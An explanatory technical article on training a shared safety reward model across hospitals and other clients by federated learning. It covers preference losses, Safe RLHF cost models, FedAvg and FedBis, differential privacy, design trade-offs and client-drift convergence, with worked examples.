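# Training a shared safety reward model by federated learning: convergence, privacy noise and conflicting preferences

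## What is being trained, by whom, and what would count as success

A reward model gives an AI system's response a score meant to reflect how good people judge the response to be. A safety reward model scores only how harmful or acceptable people find the response, regardless of how useful they think it is. Developers use these scores to train other AI systems or to block bad responses. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends the changed copy to a central server, which combines the copies.

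Suppose five hospitals run the same assistant for patients and staff. Each has a file of conversations in which the assistant gave a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose or a careless reply to a suicidal patient. No hospital has many cases of any one kind, but together they might have enough to train a decent model for judging harm. Because these are medical records, the hospitals cannot simply copy them into one database. Individual users and companies that run customer-service assistants face much the same problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* that most users do not want to hand over their prompts and preferences, and that European and Californian privacy law may forbid training on them without explicit consent.

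Hospitals use federated learning to train models on medical records, and banks use it to train fraud detectors. A safety reward model differs from these because its labels are people's opinions about what is harmful.

### From pairs of answers to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. For example, suppose a patient asks whether to double her next dose of blood thinner after missing one. One response tells her to double it, the other tells her to call the pharmacy, and a nurse labels the second as safer.

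To turn such labels into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and call the preferred response $y^+$ and the other $y^-$. The margin is $m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$, and the formula puts the probability that a person prefers $y^+$ at

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$, averaged over the pairs. At a margin of 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. At −2, the model ranks the pair wrongly and the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss is $-\sigma(-m)$, so pairs with a wide correct margin have little effect on the model, while badly misranked pairs have close to the maximum effect.

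The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A model trained on pairs can therefore learn which of two answers is safer without learning whether either one is safe.

That limitation matters more for some uses than for others. Relative scores are enough for reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores answers from the policy (the model that produces the responses) and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. They are also enough for a filter that keeps the best of several generated answers. But a filter that blocks every answer below a set score needs scores that are meaningful in absolute terms.

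### Why harm gets its own score

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the standard reference for scoring safety separately from helpfulness. It gives the example of two answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. One refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. An annotator who must say which is "better" has to weigh helpfulness against harm privately, and different annotators will do so differently. When annotators judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% for a single overall preference. The gain is modest, and two annotators still disagreed about safety in a third of cases. Hospitals whose reviewers never meet would presumably do no better without shared written instructions.

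From the two sets of labels Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. The cost model is a safety reward model with the sign reversed: a high cost means a harmful answer. Its annotators also marked every response as safe or unsafe, and "safe" meant free of risk in all 14 categories of harm on a list. With $s=+1$ for a harmful response and $s=-1$ for a harmless one, and $y_w$ now standing for the more harmful of the two, the loss for one pair is

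$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term is Bradley-Terry again. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so that zero separates safe from unsafe. This amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one that scores exactly zero.

Dai and colleagues then trained the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit. A multiplier on the cost rises when the policy breaks the limit and falls when it complies. Over three rounds, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own evaluation prompts. They also tried seven fixed weightings of reward against cost, and none balanced the two as well. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that is now very old, but later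 work still separates reward from cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same pair of scores during text generation, without changing the policy's weights. It also lists successors that replace the limit on average cost with stricter ones, because a policy can meet an average limit while still giving a few terrible answers.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a pairwise cost model must give one of two harmless answers the higher cost. In principle, the extra terms in the loss allow both costs to stay below zero, which counts as safe. But the paper shows harmless answers that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe, and it proposes training on plain safe/unsafe labels instead. Dai and colleagues had tried a similar approach, using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and found that it reduced harm much less. The two results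 come from different set-ups, so they do not settle which kind of label is better. Collecting both looks sensible, especially since a hospital's incident file probably holds single bad answers with nothing to compare them to.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method for training without pooling is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed at Google for mobile phones. Participants are called clients. One round goes as follows:

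1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data for a fixed number of passes. For a reward model, this means lowering the Bradley-Terry loss on its own pairs.
3. Each client sends the resulting weights back.
4. The server averages them, weighting client $k$ by its share $n_k/n$ of the training examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

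The aim is to minimise the loss on the pooled data, $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data and $w$ is the model's weights. If every client took a single gradient step on all of its data, the weighted average of their models would equal one gradient step on the pool, and federated training would differ from ordinary training only in where the gradients are computed. Clients take many steps because communication is slow, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds that way. However, the clients' copies of the model move apart between averages.

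McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of neural networks works, using two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged network was bad when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either of them. This is why the server starts every round by sending out one common model.

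For hospitals with 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 800 and 200 pairs, the weights $n_k/n$ are 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2%. If the smallest is a psychiatric clinic that holds most of the cases about suicide, its updates get only 2% of the weight in the average.

Reward models are usually large language models with a new final layer, and sending billions of weights back and forth every round takes a lot of bandwidth. Clients can avoid this by training and sending only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. LoRA, the common kind, keeps the original weight matrix fixed and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) freezes the base model on every client and sends only the adapters, as do Wu and colleagues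 for their preference models. *OpenFedLLM* reports that training this way fits on a single consumer graphics card, so a hospital's IT department could run it, though a phone could not.

### Why local data is not yet private data

Under FedAvg, the raw records never leave the hospital, but the updates are computed from those records and can reveal them. McMahan and colleagues gave the plainest example in a footnote to the original paper: if a model has one input per word, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Updates to large neural networks are harder to interpret, though attacks on them exist. In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns against treating either the updates or the finished model as anonymous. Someone with access to them may be able to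 work out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), on the blog of the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, tells organisations to consider attackers who watch a single client's update or follow the model's changes over time, and to add other privacy techniques where they find a risk.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest production system, in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Only approved programs running inside protected server hardware can decrypt the data, and outsiders can inspect those programs in a public log. Although the data leaves the device, the privacy guarantee is stronger than that of the older system, which kept data on the phone and uploaded gradients. The guarantee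 depends on the hardware, which has known weaknesses. So far Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, while the smallest language model that Wu and colleagues turned into a preference model has 500 million.

The guarantee in question is differential privacy. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit of data, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

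$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

This means that someone who sees the trained model can learn very little about whether any one unit was in the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including the unit can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from the allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 8$ it is nearly 3,000, so the formula alone guarantees little privacy at that level. $\delta$ has to be far smaller than one over the number of units, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could meet the definition. Training procedures meet it by limiting the size of each contribution and adding random noise, which slows learning.

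What the privacy guarantee protects depends on what counts as one unit. If the unit is one label, the guarantee hides how a nurse voted but not the conversation she voted on. If it is one example, the guarantee covers both the conversation and the label, but a patient with twenty conversations in the dataset gets much weaker protection than a patient with one, because in the worst case $\varepsilon$ grows twentyfold. The widest unit is everything one client contributes, which usually means one person's data if the client is a phone and the whole institution's data if it is a hospital. Hiding one hospital among five takes far more noise than hiding one phone among millions.

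### Three kinds of client and two goals

Clients can be people, organisations or AI agents. People are numerous, but each has little data. One of the Google training runs, for example, drew on uploads from 17.8 million phones. Organisations such as hospitals are few, hold a lot of data each, and can usually take part in every round. An agent acts through a series of steps, such as browsing a site and filling in a form, so the judge has to score a whole record of actions, not just one answer. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) notes that each client in that setting sees only a few real outcomes and human judgments, and reports that there is no known method for training a judge of agents' actions by federated learning.

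The clients also have to decide whether they want one standard of harm for every hospital or a reward model adapted to each. In the second case, the shared model is only a starting point, and each client continues training it on its own preference pairs.

A shared model can predict preferences poorly as trained but very well after each client fine-tunes it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 clients in four equal groups with opposite tastes. Some preferred elementary explanations and others PhD-level ones, and some liked jokes while others did not. The FedAvg model predicted 50.40% of held-out preferences correctly, no better than chance. After ten further training steps on each client's own data, its accuracy was 93.45%, slightly higher than that of separate models for each group.

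Judging harm may not be like judging humour. The hospitals would probably agree about a wrong dose but disagree about how much a clinician's assistant should reveal about lethal quantities. Adapting the judge to each hospital seems a bad idea for the first kind of question, because a judge tuned to a hospital's own labels would also learn to miss the harms that hospital misses. For the second kind, *Federated Agent Optimization* reasonably warns that a single global judge may be wrong for every client.

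### Four tests

The experiments on federated preference models do not yet answer the safety question. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on judgments of summaries and on the number of likes that answers received on Reddit. They did use 44,600 prompts from the Safe RLHF data in one experiment, but they scored the outcome by how often the policy's answers beat GPT-4's on a general benchmark. Kim and colleagues used summaries and style. For a shared judge of harm, success means passing all four of these tests:

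- The model is about as accurate as one trained on the same data in one place. Researchers can check this with public data; the hospitals cannot, since pooling is the thing they are unable to do. Perfect accuracy is not the yardstick either. The cost models of Dai and colleagues, trained on pooled data, ranked only 70% to 76% of test pairs correctly. And where clients flatly contradict each other, pooled training may itself be poor: in the experiment by Kim and colleagues it reached 50.45%.
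- No group of clients is badly served. Behind the 50.40% that Kim and colleagues measured before adaptation, one group stood at about 20% and another at about 80%. The figure to report is the worst group's.
- The model still detects rare harms. If one test case in 200 involves a suicidal patient, a model that gets every such case wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy, which nobody would notice. The useful number is the share of truly harmful answers that the model catches, category by category.
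- The privacy guarantee is explicit: a value of $\varepsilon$, a value of $\delta$, the unit they protect, and the parties the clients must trust for the guarantee to hold. NIST, the US standards agency, says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, to help buyers judge such promises. "The data never left the hospital" is true of FedAvg and does not pass this test.

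## Choosing what each client computes and sends

So far the hospitals have been sending the weights of a reward model. They could instead send the weights of a selector, which compares two responses and picks the better one, or the weights of the policy after tuning it on their own preference pairs. Or they could send only scores for responses that the server generated. The choice determines what hardware a hospital needs, what the server could find out about its patients, and whether the hospitals end up with a model for judging harm that they can use elsewhere.

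### Reward model weights

Sending reward model weights is the most direct design, because averaging the clients' weights produces the shared reward model. This model can score single responses, and the extra loss terms of Dai and colleagues can set its boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Each client needs hardware that can train a language model, but the model need not be large. Kim and colleagues trained adapters on a model with half a billion parameters over 200 rounds.

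The server sees every client's new weights in every round, unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum. A single judgment is harder to pick out of a large hospital's update, which mixes thousands of them, than out of a small client's. In one dataset that Wu and colleagues used, the smallest client holds a single preference pair, so its whole update comes from one person's opinion of two texts.

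### Why a selector is cheaper to train

Wu and colleagues wanted a model that phones could train more easily than a reward model. To compute a gradient, training software has to keep the intermediate results of each pass through the model, known as the computation graph. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two rewards, so the software makes one pass for each response and normally keeps both graphs until it has the difference. Wu and colleagues instead use a selector, which takes the prompt and both responses as one text and outputs "A" or "B", so it needs only one pass and one graph.

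How much this saves depends on the length of the prompt. For a 400-token post with two 50-token summaries, a reward model processes the post twice, once with each summary, for a total of 900 tokens, while a selector processes 500. For a 30-token question with two 300-token answers, the totals are 660 and 630, so the saving almost disappears. A reward model can also be trained with only one computation graph in memory at a time, though this takes longer. The client computes both rewards without storing a graph, uses them to calculate the slope of the loss, and then processes the two responses again one at a time. Wu and colleagues argue that a selector saves resources, but they do not measure memory or training time. They also do not compare it with a federated reward model, so their results cannot show which is more accurate.

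A selector cannot score a single response, which is a drawback for safety. To use it as a filter, a developer would have to compare each answer with a fixed reference, such as a refusal. A hospital whose incident file holds single bad answers would have to write a safe alternative to each before training on them. Ranking four candidate answers takes four scores from a reward model but six comparisons from a selector, and the comparisons can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

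### FedBis, step by step

The selector method of Wu and colleagues is called FedBis, short for federated binary selector, and they presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Each client collects preference pairs. A user puts a question to a language model on the phone, the model writes two responses, and the user picks one. In the experiments, existing datasets stood in for this step.
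2. The client enters every pair twice, once in each order, with the label switched. Language models that compare two texts often favour one position whatever the texts contain. With both orders in the data, a selector that always answered "A" would be wrong half the time.
3. The clients train a shared selector by federated averaging of adapters, with an ordinary classification loss. Each of the 500 rounds involves a few clients, picked at random, and 30 local steps.
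4. The server takes prompts of its own, has the policy write two or more responses to each, and uses the finished selector to label every pair.
5. The server trains the policy on these labelled pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to response $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the same probability before training. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the loss is

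$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward. A response has a high reward if training has made it much more likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other lowers the loss only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps moving the policy further.

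The clients are finished after step 3. The server does the compute-intensive work of generating text and training the policy, and it can repeat that work for a new policy without involving the clients again. Step 4 has a small weakness because the published rule labels each pair in only one order. Running the selector in both orders and dropping the pairs where its answer changes would remove any position bias that remained after training.

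For the averaging in step 3, the published formula weights each returned model by the client's share $p_m$ times the total number of clients divided by the number picked. Unless all shares are equal, these weights add up to one only on average over many draws. If the shares followed the amount of data, the largest client in the summary experiment, with 14% of the pairs, would get a weight of about 1.5 whenever the server picked it. Hospitals of unequal size should normalise the weights within each round.

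### What FedBis achieved

The first experiment concerned summaries of Reddit posts. The clients were 53 real annotators, who had labelled 92,858 pairs between them, from 1 pair to 12,985 each, and the server picked 5 per round. For steps 4 and 5 the server had another 42,782 posts. Wu and colleagues then had the policy summarise 6,553 new posts and asked a judge model, Auto-J, whether each summary was better than the one a person had written. The win rates were:

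| Training method | Gemma-2B as policy | LLaMA-2-7B as policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 67.27% | 76.79% |
| Federated DPO | 49.03% | 77.02% |
| FedBis, 0.5B selector | 86.69% | 89.63% |
| FedBis, 2B selector | 77.34% | 86.22% |
| FedBis, 7B selector | 82.56% | 91.87% |

The gains are large, and the smallest selector did best with Gemma-2B, which is good news for clients with weak hardware. But the results also show that the policy's win rate is a poor measure of the selector. The 2B selector came last with both policies, and there is no obvious reason why it should be a worse judge than one a quarter of its size. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the selectors agreed with held-out human choices, which would be the main result for a safety judge.

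The improvement was much smaller in the second experiment, on question answering. Wu and colleagues divided 260,814 pairs of Reddit answers among 200 simulated clients, each with its own mix of 18 topics, and picked 10 clients per round. They scored the policy by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to GPT-4's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0, a general benchmark, after correcting for length. Gemma-2B started at 2.40% and reached 3.28% with federated DPO and 3.85% with FedBis when the server used Reddit questions in step 4. Its best result, with prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, was 4.58%, nearly double the starting value, but the policy still lost about 19 out of 20 comparisons. Generating four responses per prompt instead of two did not help Gemma-2B. With LLaMA-2-7B, FedBis raised the score from 4.80% to at most 5.25%, a difference within the margins of error. FedBiscuit,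 a version with several selectors for clients with different preferences, reached 5.63%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that federated DPO made Gemma-2B much worse at summaries because of the texts it was trained on. Federated DPO trains the policy on the clients' own pairs, which contain summaries that Gemma-2B would be unlikely to write. FedBis trains it on pairs that it generated itself, so it learns from the labels which of its own outputs to favor. Wu and colleagues call this explanation plausible but did not test it. A simple test would be to run ordinary DPO on the clients' pooled pairs. If the win rate also fell, the cause would be the texts rather than the averaging.

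The experiment can't separate this explanation from others. LLaMA-2-7B did not get worse after federated DPO on the same pairs, although its summaries may have been closer to those in the data. FedBis also had 42,782 extra posts from the server to train on, which federated DPO lacked. The explanation may still be right, and it fits what DPO's users generally believe about training data.

None of these results measure safety, not even the 4.58%, because the Safe RLHF dataset supplied only prompts. The selector was trained on Reddit votes and instructed to pick a "helpful response that is precise, concise, and casual". Given two answers to a request for dangerous information, it might well label the more forthcoming one as better. Nobody checked whether the policy became more or less willing to give harmful answers, and AlpacaEval would not show it. *Vision Paper* (2026), a research agenda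 for distributed alignment, similarly criticizes AlpacaEval and the related MT-Bench for measuring only aggregate quality and not how evenly a model serves different groups.

The procedure should carry over from summaries to harm. Hospitals could ask their nurses which of two answers is less harmful and train a selector on their choices. The selector's accuracy is unknown, because nurses may agree about harm more or less often than the annotators agreed about summaries. The summary annotators also met occasionally to agree on standards, which staff at separate hospitals would not do unless someone arranged it.

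### Policy weights

The federated DPO baseline comes from OpenFedLLM, a framework by Ye and colleagues. Each client runs DPO on its own preference pairs, and the server averages the resulting policies. Ye and colleagues left out the reward model because they argue that a one-step method suits federated training better. Training a reward model first adds a stage, and the reinforcement learning that follows is often unstable. Instability is a bigger problem in a federation because restarting a failed run means calling every client back.

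The computation and communication are also manageable for an organisation. A client trains and sends 4.2 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, or 0.06%. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 8 megabytes each way per round, compared with over 13 gigabytes for the whole model. Ye and colleagues give a training time of one to two hours per client for 100 rounds.

Their experiments, unlike those on FedBis, tested safety directly. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training and used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They split its 161,000 pairs among 5 clients and picked 2 clients per round. They then counted how often the policy refused the harmful requests in the standard AdvBench collection. The starting model refused 15.58%, a model trained on one client's data alone refused 31.35%, and the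 FedAvg model refused 39.04%. The model trained with SCAFFOLD, a variant of FedAvg that corrects for differences between clients, refused 44.81%. The FedProx model, trained by a method that holds each client's model close to the shared one, refused 19.23%.

Several clients together trained a safer policy than one client could alone, at least by this measure. On a second test of harmlessness, the FedAvg model scored 75.86% and the single-client model 74.14%. Both percentages fit a test with 58 questions, in which case the difference is one question. The clients' data came from one dataset, which is an easier setting than real hospitals would be. The comparison also includes no model trained on the pooled data, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost by not pooling the data. Even the best policy complied with more than half of the AdvBench requests.

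The larger problem for hospitals that want a shared judge is that this design produces an assistant instead. In principle, anyone who has both the trained policy and the starting one could still use them as a judge by computing $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ for a response and treating it as a reward. But HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so a policy trained on it would give a score that combines both, and scoring each response would require running two large models.

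Other policy-sharing methods assume that each client already has a judge, so they don't need to learn one. In FedRLHF, the feedback and the reward function stay with the client, and the server combines only the policies. *FIRM* (2025) trains clients' policies against two ready-made rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When half of the clients switched to a different helpfulness model, both rewards still rose about as fast. This is encouraging for organisations with their own scoring tools, but *FIRM* did not vary the harmlessness model in that test, and disagreement about harm could be harder to handle.

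Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, reverse the usual arrangement by having the server average the base model while each client keeps a private adapter for its own preferences. Their method gave smaller gradients than ordinary federated DPO, a sign that training was closer to convergence, but was only competitive with it in predicting each client's preferences. Sending the base model also loses most of the bandwidth savings of sending only adapters. Another problem is that a private adapter can undo what the shared base model has learned about safety. *Vision Paper* lists as an open question how to enforce safety rules for everyone when each client has its own adapter.

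Sharing a policy carries two more risks, one to privacy and one to safety. A policy generates text, and Ye and colleagues warn that a large language model can memorise parts of its training data. A policy tuned on clinical conversations might therefore repeat pieces of them to anyone who finds the right prompt. A reward model trained on the same conversations would output only a number, which makes this kind of leak harder, although its weights may still contain the information. On safety, *FedDetox* (2026) points out that private data often contains hateful or toxic text, such as an angry email, and that preference training on unfiltered client data can wipe out a model's existing safeguards. A bad reward model does damage only once someone uses it for training or filtering, so there is time to test it first.

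Some recent experiments are also very small. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used five clients with 120 pairs each and cut the texts to 300 characters. Half of its data came from HH-RLHF, but 600 pairs are too few to show much about rare harms.

### Scores without weights

In the last design, each client keeps its scoring model local. The server generates responses and sends them to the clients, which send back scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) uses this design with 2,554 survey questions about politics, religion and other public issues, treating each country as one client. The policy predicts how people would answer a question, each country's local model scores the prediction, and the server combines the scores into a single reward to train the policy. *APPA* (2026)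 works the same way, with each group returning one reward per response.

In both systems, however, the local judge came from an earlier round of federated learning in which the groups trained a shared preference predictor, so scores replaced weights only in the second stage. A client with plenty of data could train its own judge from scratch, but one with few cases, like the psychiatric clinic with 200 pairs, would need help from the others.

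*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a system can work without averaging the reward models, in this case for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains its own reward model, which can be of any design. A small router network decides whose reward model should judge a given response, and federated averaging applies only to the router. Despite the title, the paper's February version had clients upload their complete reward models to the server, which passed them on to every other client. That exposes more than plain federated averaging does, since each hospital would receive a full copy of every other hospital's reward model.

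Lu and colleagues corrected this in the May 2026 version. The reward models stay with the clients, and the server requests each score from one client. Because one client's scores might run from −2 to 2 and another's from 50 to 90, each client first subtracts the average score on its training data and divides by the standard deviation. But a hospital whose training data contain mostly dangerous answers would then give a typical dangerous answer a score near zero, the same score that a hospital with mostly harmless answers would give a typical harmless one. Hospitals would do better to calculate the average and standard deviation on a common set of test responses.

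The February experiments are still useful because they compare several designs on the same tasks. Three clients held data on detailed descriptions, medical images and text in images. Lu and colleagues used each kind of reward to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and a judge model rated its answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics together. When all clients had the same kind of reward model, averaging the weights scored 8.25 on the medical questions and routing scored 8.58. On the other two tasks they differed by less than 0.1. A reward model trained on the pooled data scored only 6.94 on the medical questions. I don't expect that gap to appear elsewhere, because a model trained on pooled data should be hard to beat.

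The case for sending scores is stronger when the clients' models have different architectures, because their weights can't be averaged. The choice of client mattered a great deal in that setting. One client had a weak reward model, which on its own produced a policy that scored 3.44 on detailed descriptions, while the other two clients' policies scored about 7. A plain average of all three clients' scores gave 4.97, and routing gave 7.73. Hospitals that have bought different systems would face the same problem, and they would need a way to identify a weak reward model before relying on its scores for safety.

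Scores take little bandwidth to send, but computing them is a lot of work for the client. If the server trains a policy on 10,000 prompts with 8 responses each, a client that scores every response has to run its reward model 80,000 times. The scores would fit in about 320 kilobytes, but the server cannot continue training without them, so the client has to stay online throughout. Routing reduces the load because only one client scores each response. The clients end up without a shared reward model, although the server could train one on the scores it has collected.

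A score also reveals less than a set of weights only if the server does not misuse its ability to choose the questions. The server could send thousands of invented responses and fit its own model to the scores, ending up with a copy of the hospital's judge. It could also send a conversation that it suspects is in the hospital's records and check for an unusually confident score. Secure aggregation helps when the server needs only the sum of all clients' scores, but not when a router queries one client at a time. The router can also reveal what kind of data each client holds. In the May version, Lu and colleagues train it to recognise which client an example came from, so a server could give it a question about lithium overdose and see which hospital handles such cases.

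The least demanding variant needs far fewer scores. *Federated Agent Optimization* suggests that a language model on the server could write a reward function or a rubric (a written list of criteria). Each client would score the proposal against its own private outcomes and return only the score. For the hospitals, the rubric might require any answer about doses to tell the patient to confirm with a pharmacist, and each hospital would report how many of its known incidents the rubric catches. No client trains anything, and people can read the result. The method is so far only a proposal, and a rubric could miss harms that reviewers recognise but can't easily put into words.

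### Matching the design to the client

Hospitals with similar software should probably send reward model weights under secure aggregation, since they need scores for single answers and have the graphics cards to train the model. Phones are better suited to training a small selector, if they can train a language model at all. Operators of AI agents often use different models and each have few real outcomes, which suggests they should send scores, but this is a guess based on how the designs work. None of the experiments above trained a shared judge on harm labels alone.

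| What the client sends | What the client must do | What the server could learn | Which clients it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model weights | Train a small language model, with two passes per pair | Each client's judgments through its update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Organisations that want one judge for filtering and training |
| Selector weights | Train a small language model, with one pass per pair | Much the same as for reward model weights | People's devices with limited memory, if comparing answers is enough |
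| Policy weights | Train adapters for a large model on one graphics card | The client's preferences, and possibly pieces of its text | Organisations that want a shared assistant more than a shared judge |
| Scores for the server's responses | Keep a judge of its own and stay online | The judge's behaviour on any text the server chooses | Organisations or agent operators whose models differ |
| Scores for a written rubric | Check each proposal against its own records | How well each rubric fits the client's records | Clients with few cases or no training hardware |

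## Getting the shared model to converge

Hospitals can still end up with a poor shared model even if their nurses would agree on every label, because they see different cases. The psychiatric clinic's pairs are mostly about suicide, and the largest hospital's are mostly about doses. Local training moves the weights of each hospital's copy towards the values that best suit its own cases, which is called client drift. Better optimisation can correct client drift, but it can't resolve the disagreement when hospitals give the same pair opposite labels.

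### Client drift with two clients

Suppose the model has a single weight $w$ and two clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is $\frac12 w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and client B's is $\frac12\cdot 4(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The factor 4 is B's curvature, which makes B's loss four times as steep as A's at the same distance from their respective minima. The average loss is lowest where the two slopes cancel, $w+4(w-1)=0$, which gives $w=0.8$.

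With a step size of 0.1, each gradient step multiplies A's distance from its optimum by 0.9 and B's by 0.6. If both start from $w$, then after $k$ steps A has $0.9^k w$ and B has $1-0.6^k(1-w)$. FedAvg settles where the average of these two equals the $w$ that the server sent out:

$$w = \frac{1-0.6^k}{(1-0.9^k)+(1-0.6^k)}.$$

One local step per round gives 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which is the correct answer. Ten give 0.994/1.645, or about 0.60, and the average loss there is 24% above its minimum. More rounds don't help, because the server gets back the same 0.60 it sent out. After ten steps B has covered over 99% of the distance to its optimum, so its steeper loss has less effect on the average. With very many local steps the result is 0.5, halfway between the two optima. If both curvatures were equal, 0.5 would be correct and there would be no bias.

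Many local steps do reduce communication, as these results for the same two clients show. The last column counts the rounds needed to get within 0.01 of the final value, starting from $w=0$.

| Local training in each round | Final value of $w$ | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 0.1 | 0.80 | 16 |
| 5 steps of 0.1 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 10 steps of 0.1 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.78 | 18 |
| 10 steps of 0.1 with a proximal term | 0.71 | 10 |
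| 10 steps of 0.1 with exact control variates | 0.80 | 3 |

Smaller steps remove most of the bias but also most of the saving. A common compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them over the rounds, so the model moves quickly at first and the bias fades later.

FedProx adds a proximal term, $\frac{\rho}{2}(w-w_t)^2$, to each client's loss, where $w_t$ is the model the server sent out and $\rho=4$ in the table. This reduces the bias without removing it, and a larger $\rho$ slows training.

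SCAFFOLD uses control variates to correct the direction of each step. The client subtracts its own gradient at $w_t$ and adds the average gradient of all clients. At $w=0.8$, A's slope is +0.8 and B's is −0.8, so after the correction both are zero and neither client moves. This correction requires clients to exchange gradients as well as weights. SCAFFOLD avoids an extra exchange by using estimates from earlier rounds, but these go out of date when a client misses several rounds. This toy example is only a rough guide, since FedProx did much worse than plain FedAvg in Ye and colleagues' safety experiment.

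The simplest remedy for hospitals is probably to take few local steps per round. An adapter of a few megabytes takes seconds to send, so they have little reason to accept the bias to save rounds, although extra rounds are a bigger drawback once the clients add privacy noise.

Another bias comes from the usual rule that each client makes a fixed number of passes over its data. A hospital with 4,000 pairs then takes 20 times as many steps as a clinic with 200, and its update also gets 20 times the weight in the average. With small steps, a client's influence grows with the square of the amount of data it has. For the five hospitals, this reduces the psychiatric clinic's effective weight from 2% to about 0.13%. Giving every client the same number of steps prevents this, as does FedNova, which adjusts each update for the number of steps that produced it.

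### Why averaging adapters adds a second error

FedAvg is meant to average the clients' models by averaging the parameters they send. This doesn't work for LoRA adapters, because each adapter's correction is a product $BA$ and the server usually averages $B$ and $A$ separately. The product of those averages generally differs from the average of the clients' products.

Suppose both factors are single numbers, and one client has the factors (1, 1) while the other has (−1, −1). Both products are 1, so the clients have identical models. But the averaged factors are (0, 0), and their product is 0, so the server loses the correction that the clients shared. Further training cannot restore it, because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, and both are zero.

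For two clients with equal weight, the error is exactly

$$\frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2}{2}-\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\frac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2).$$

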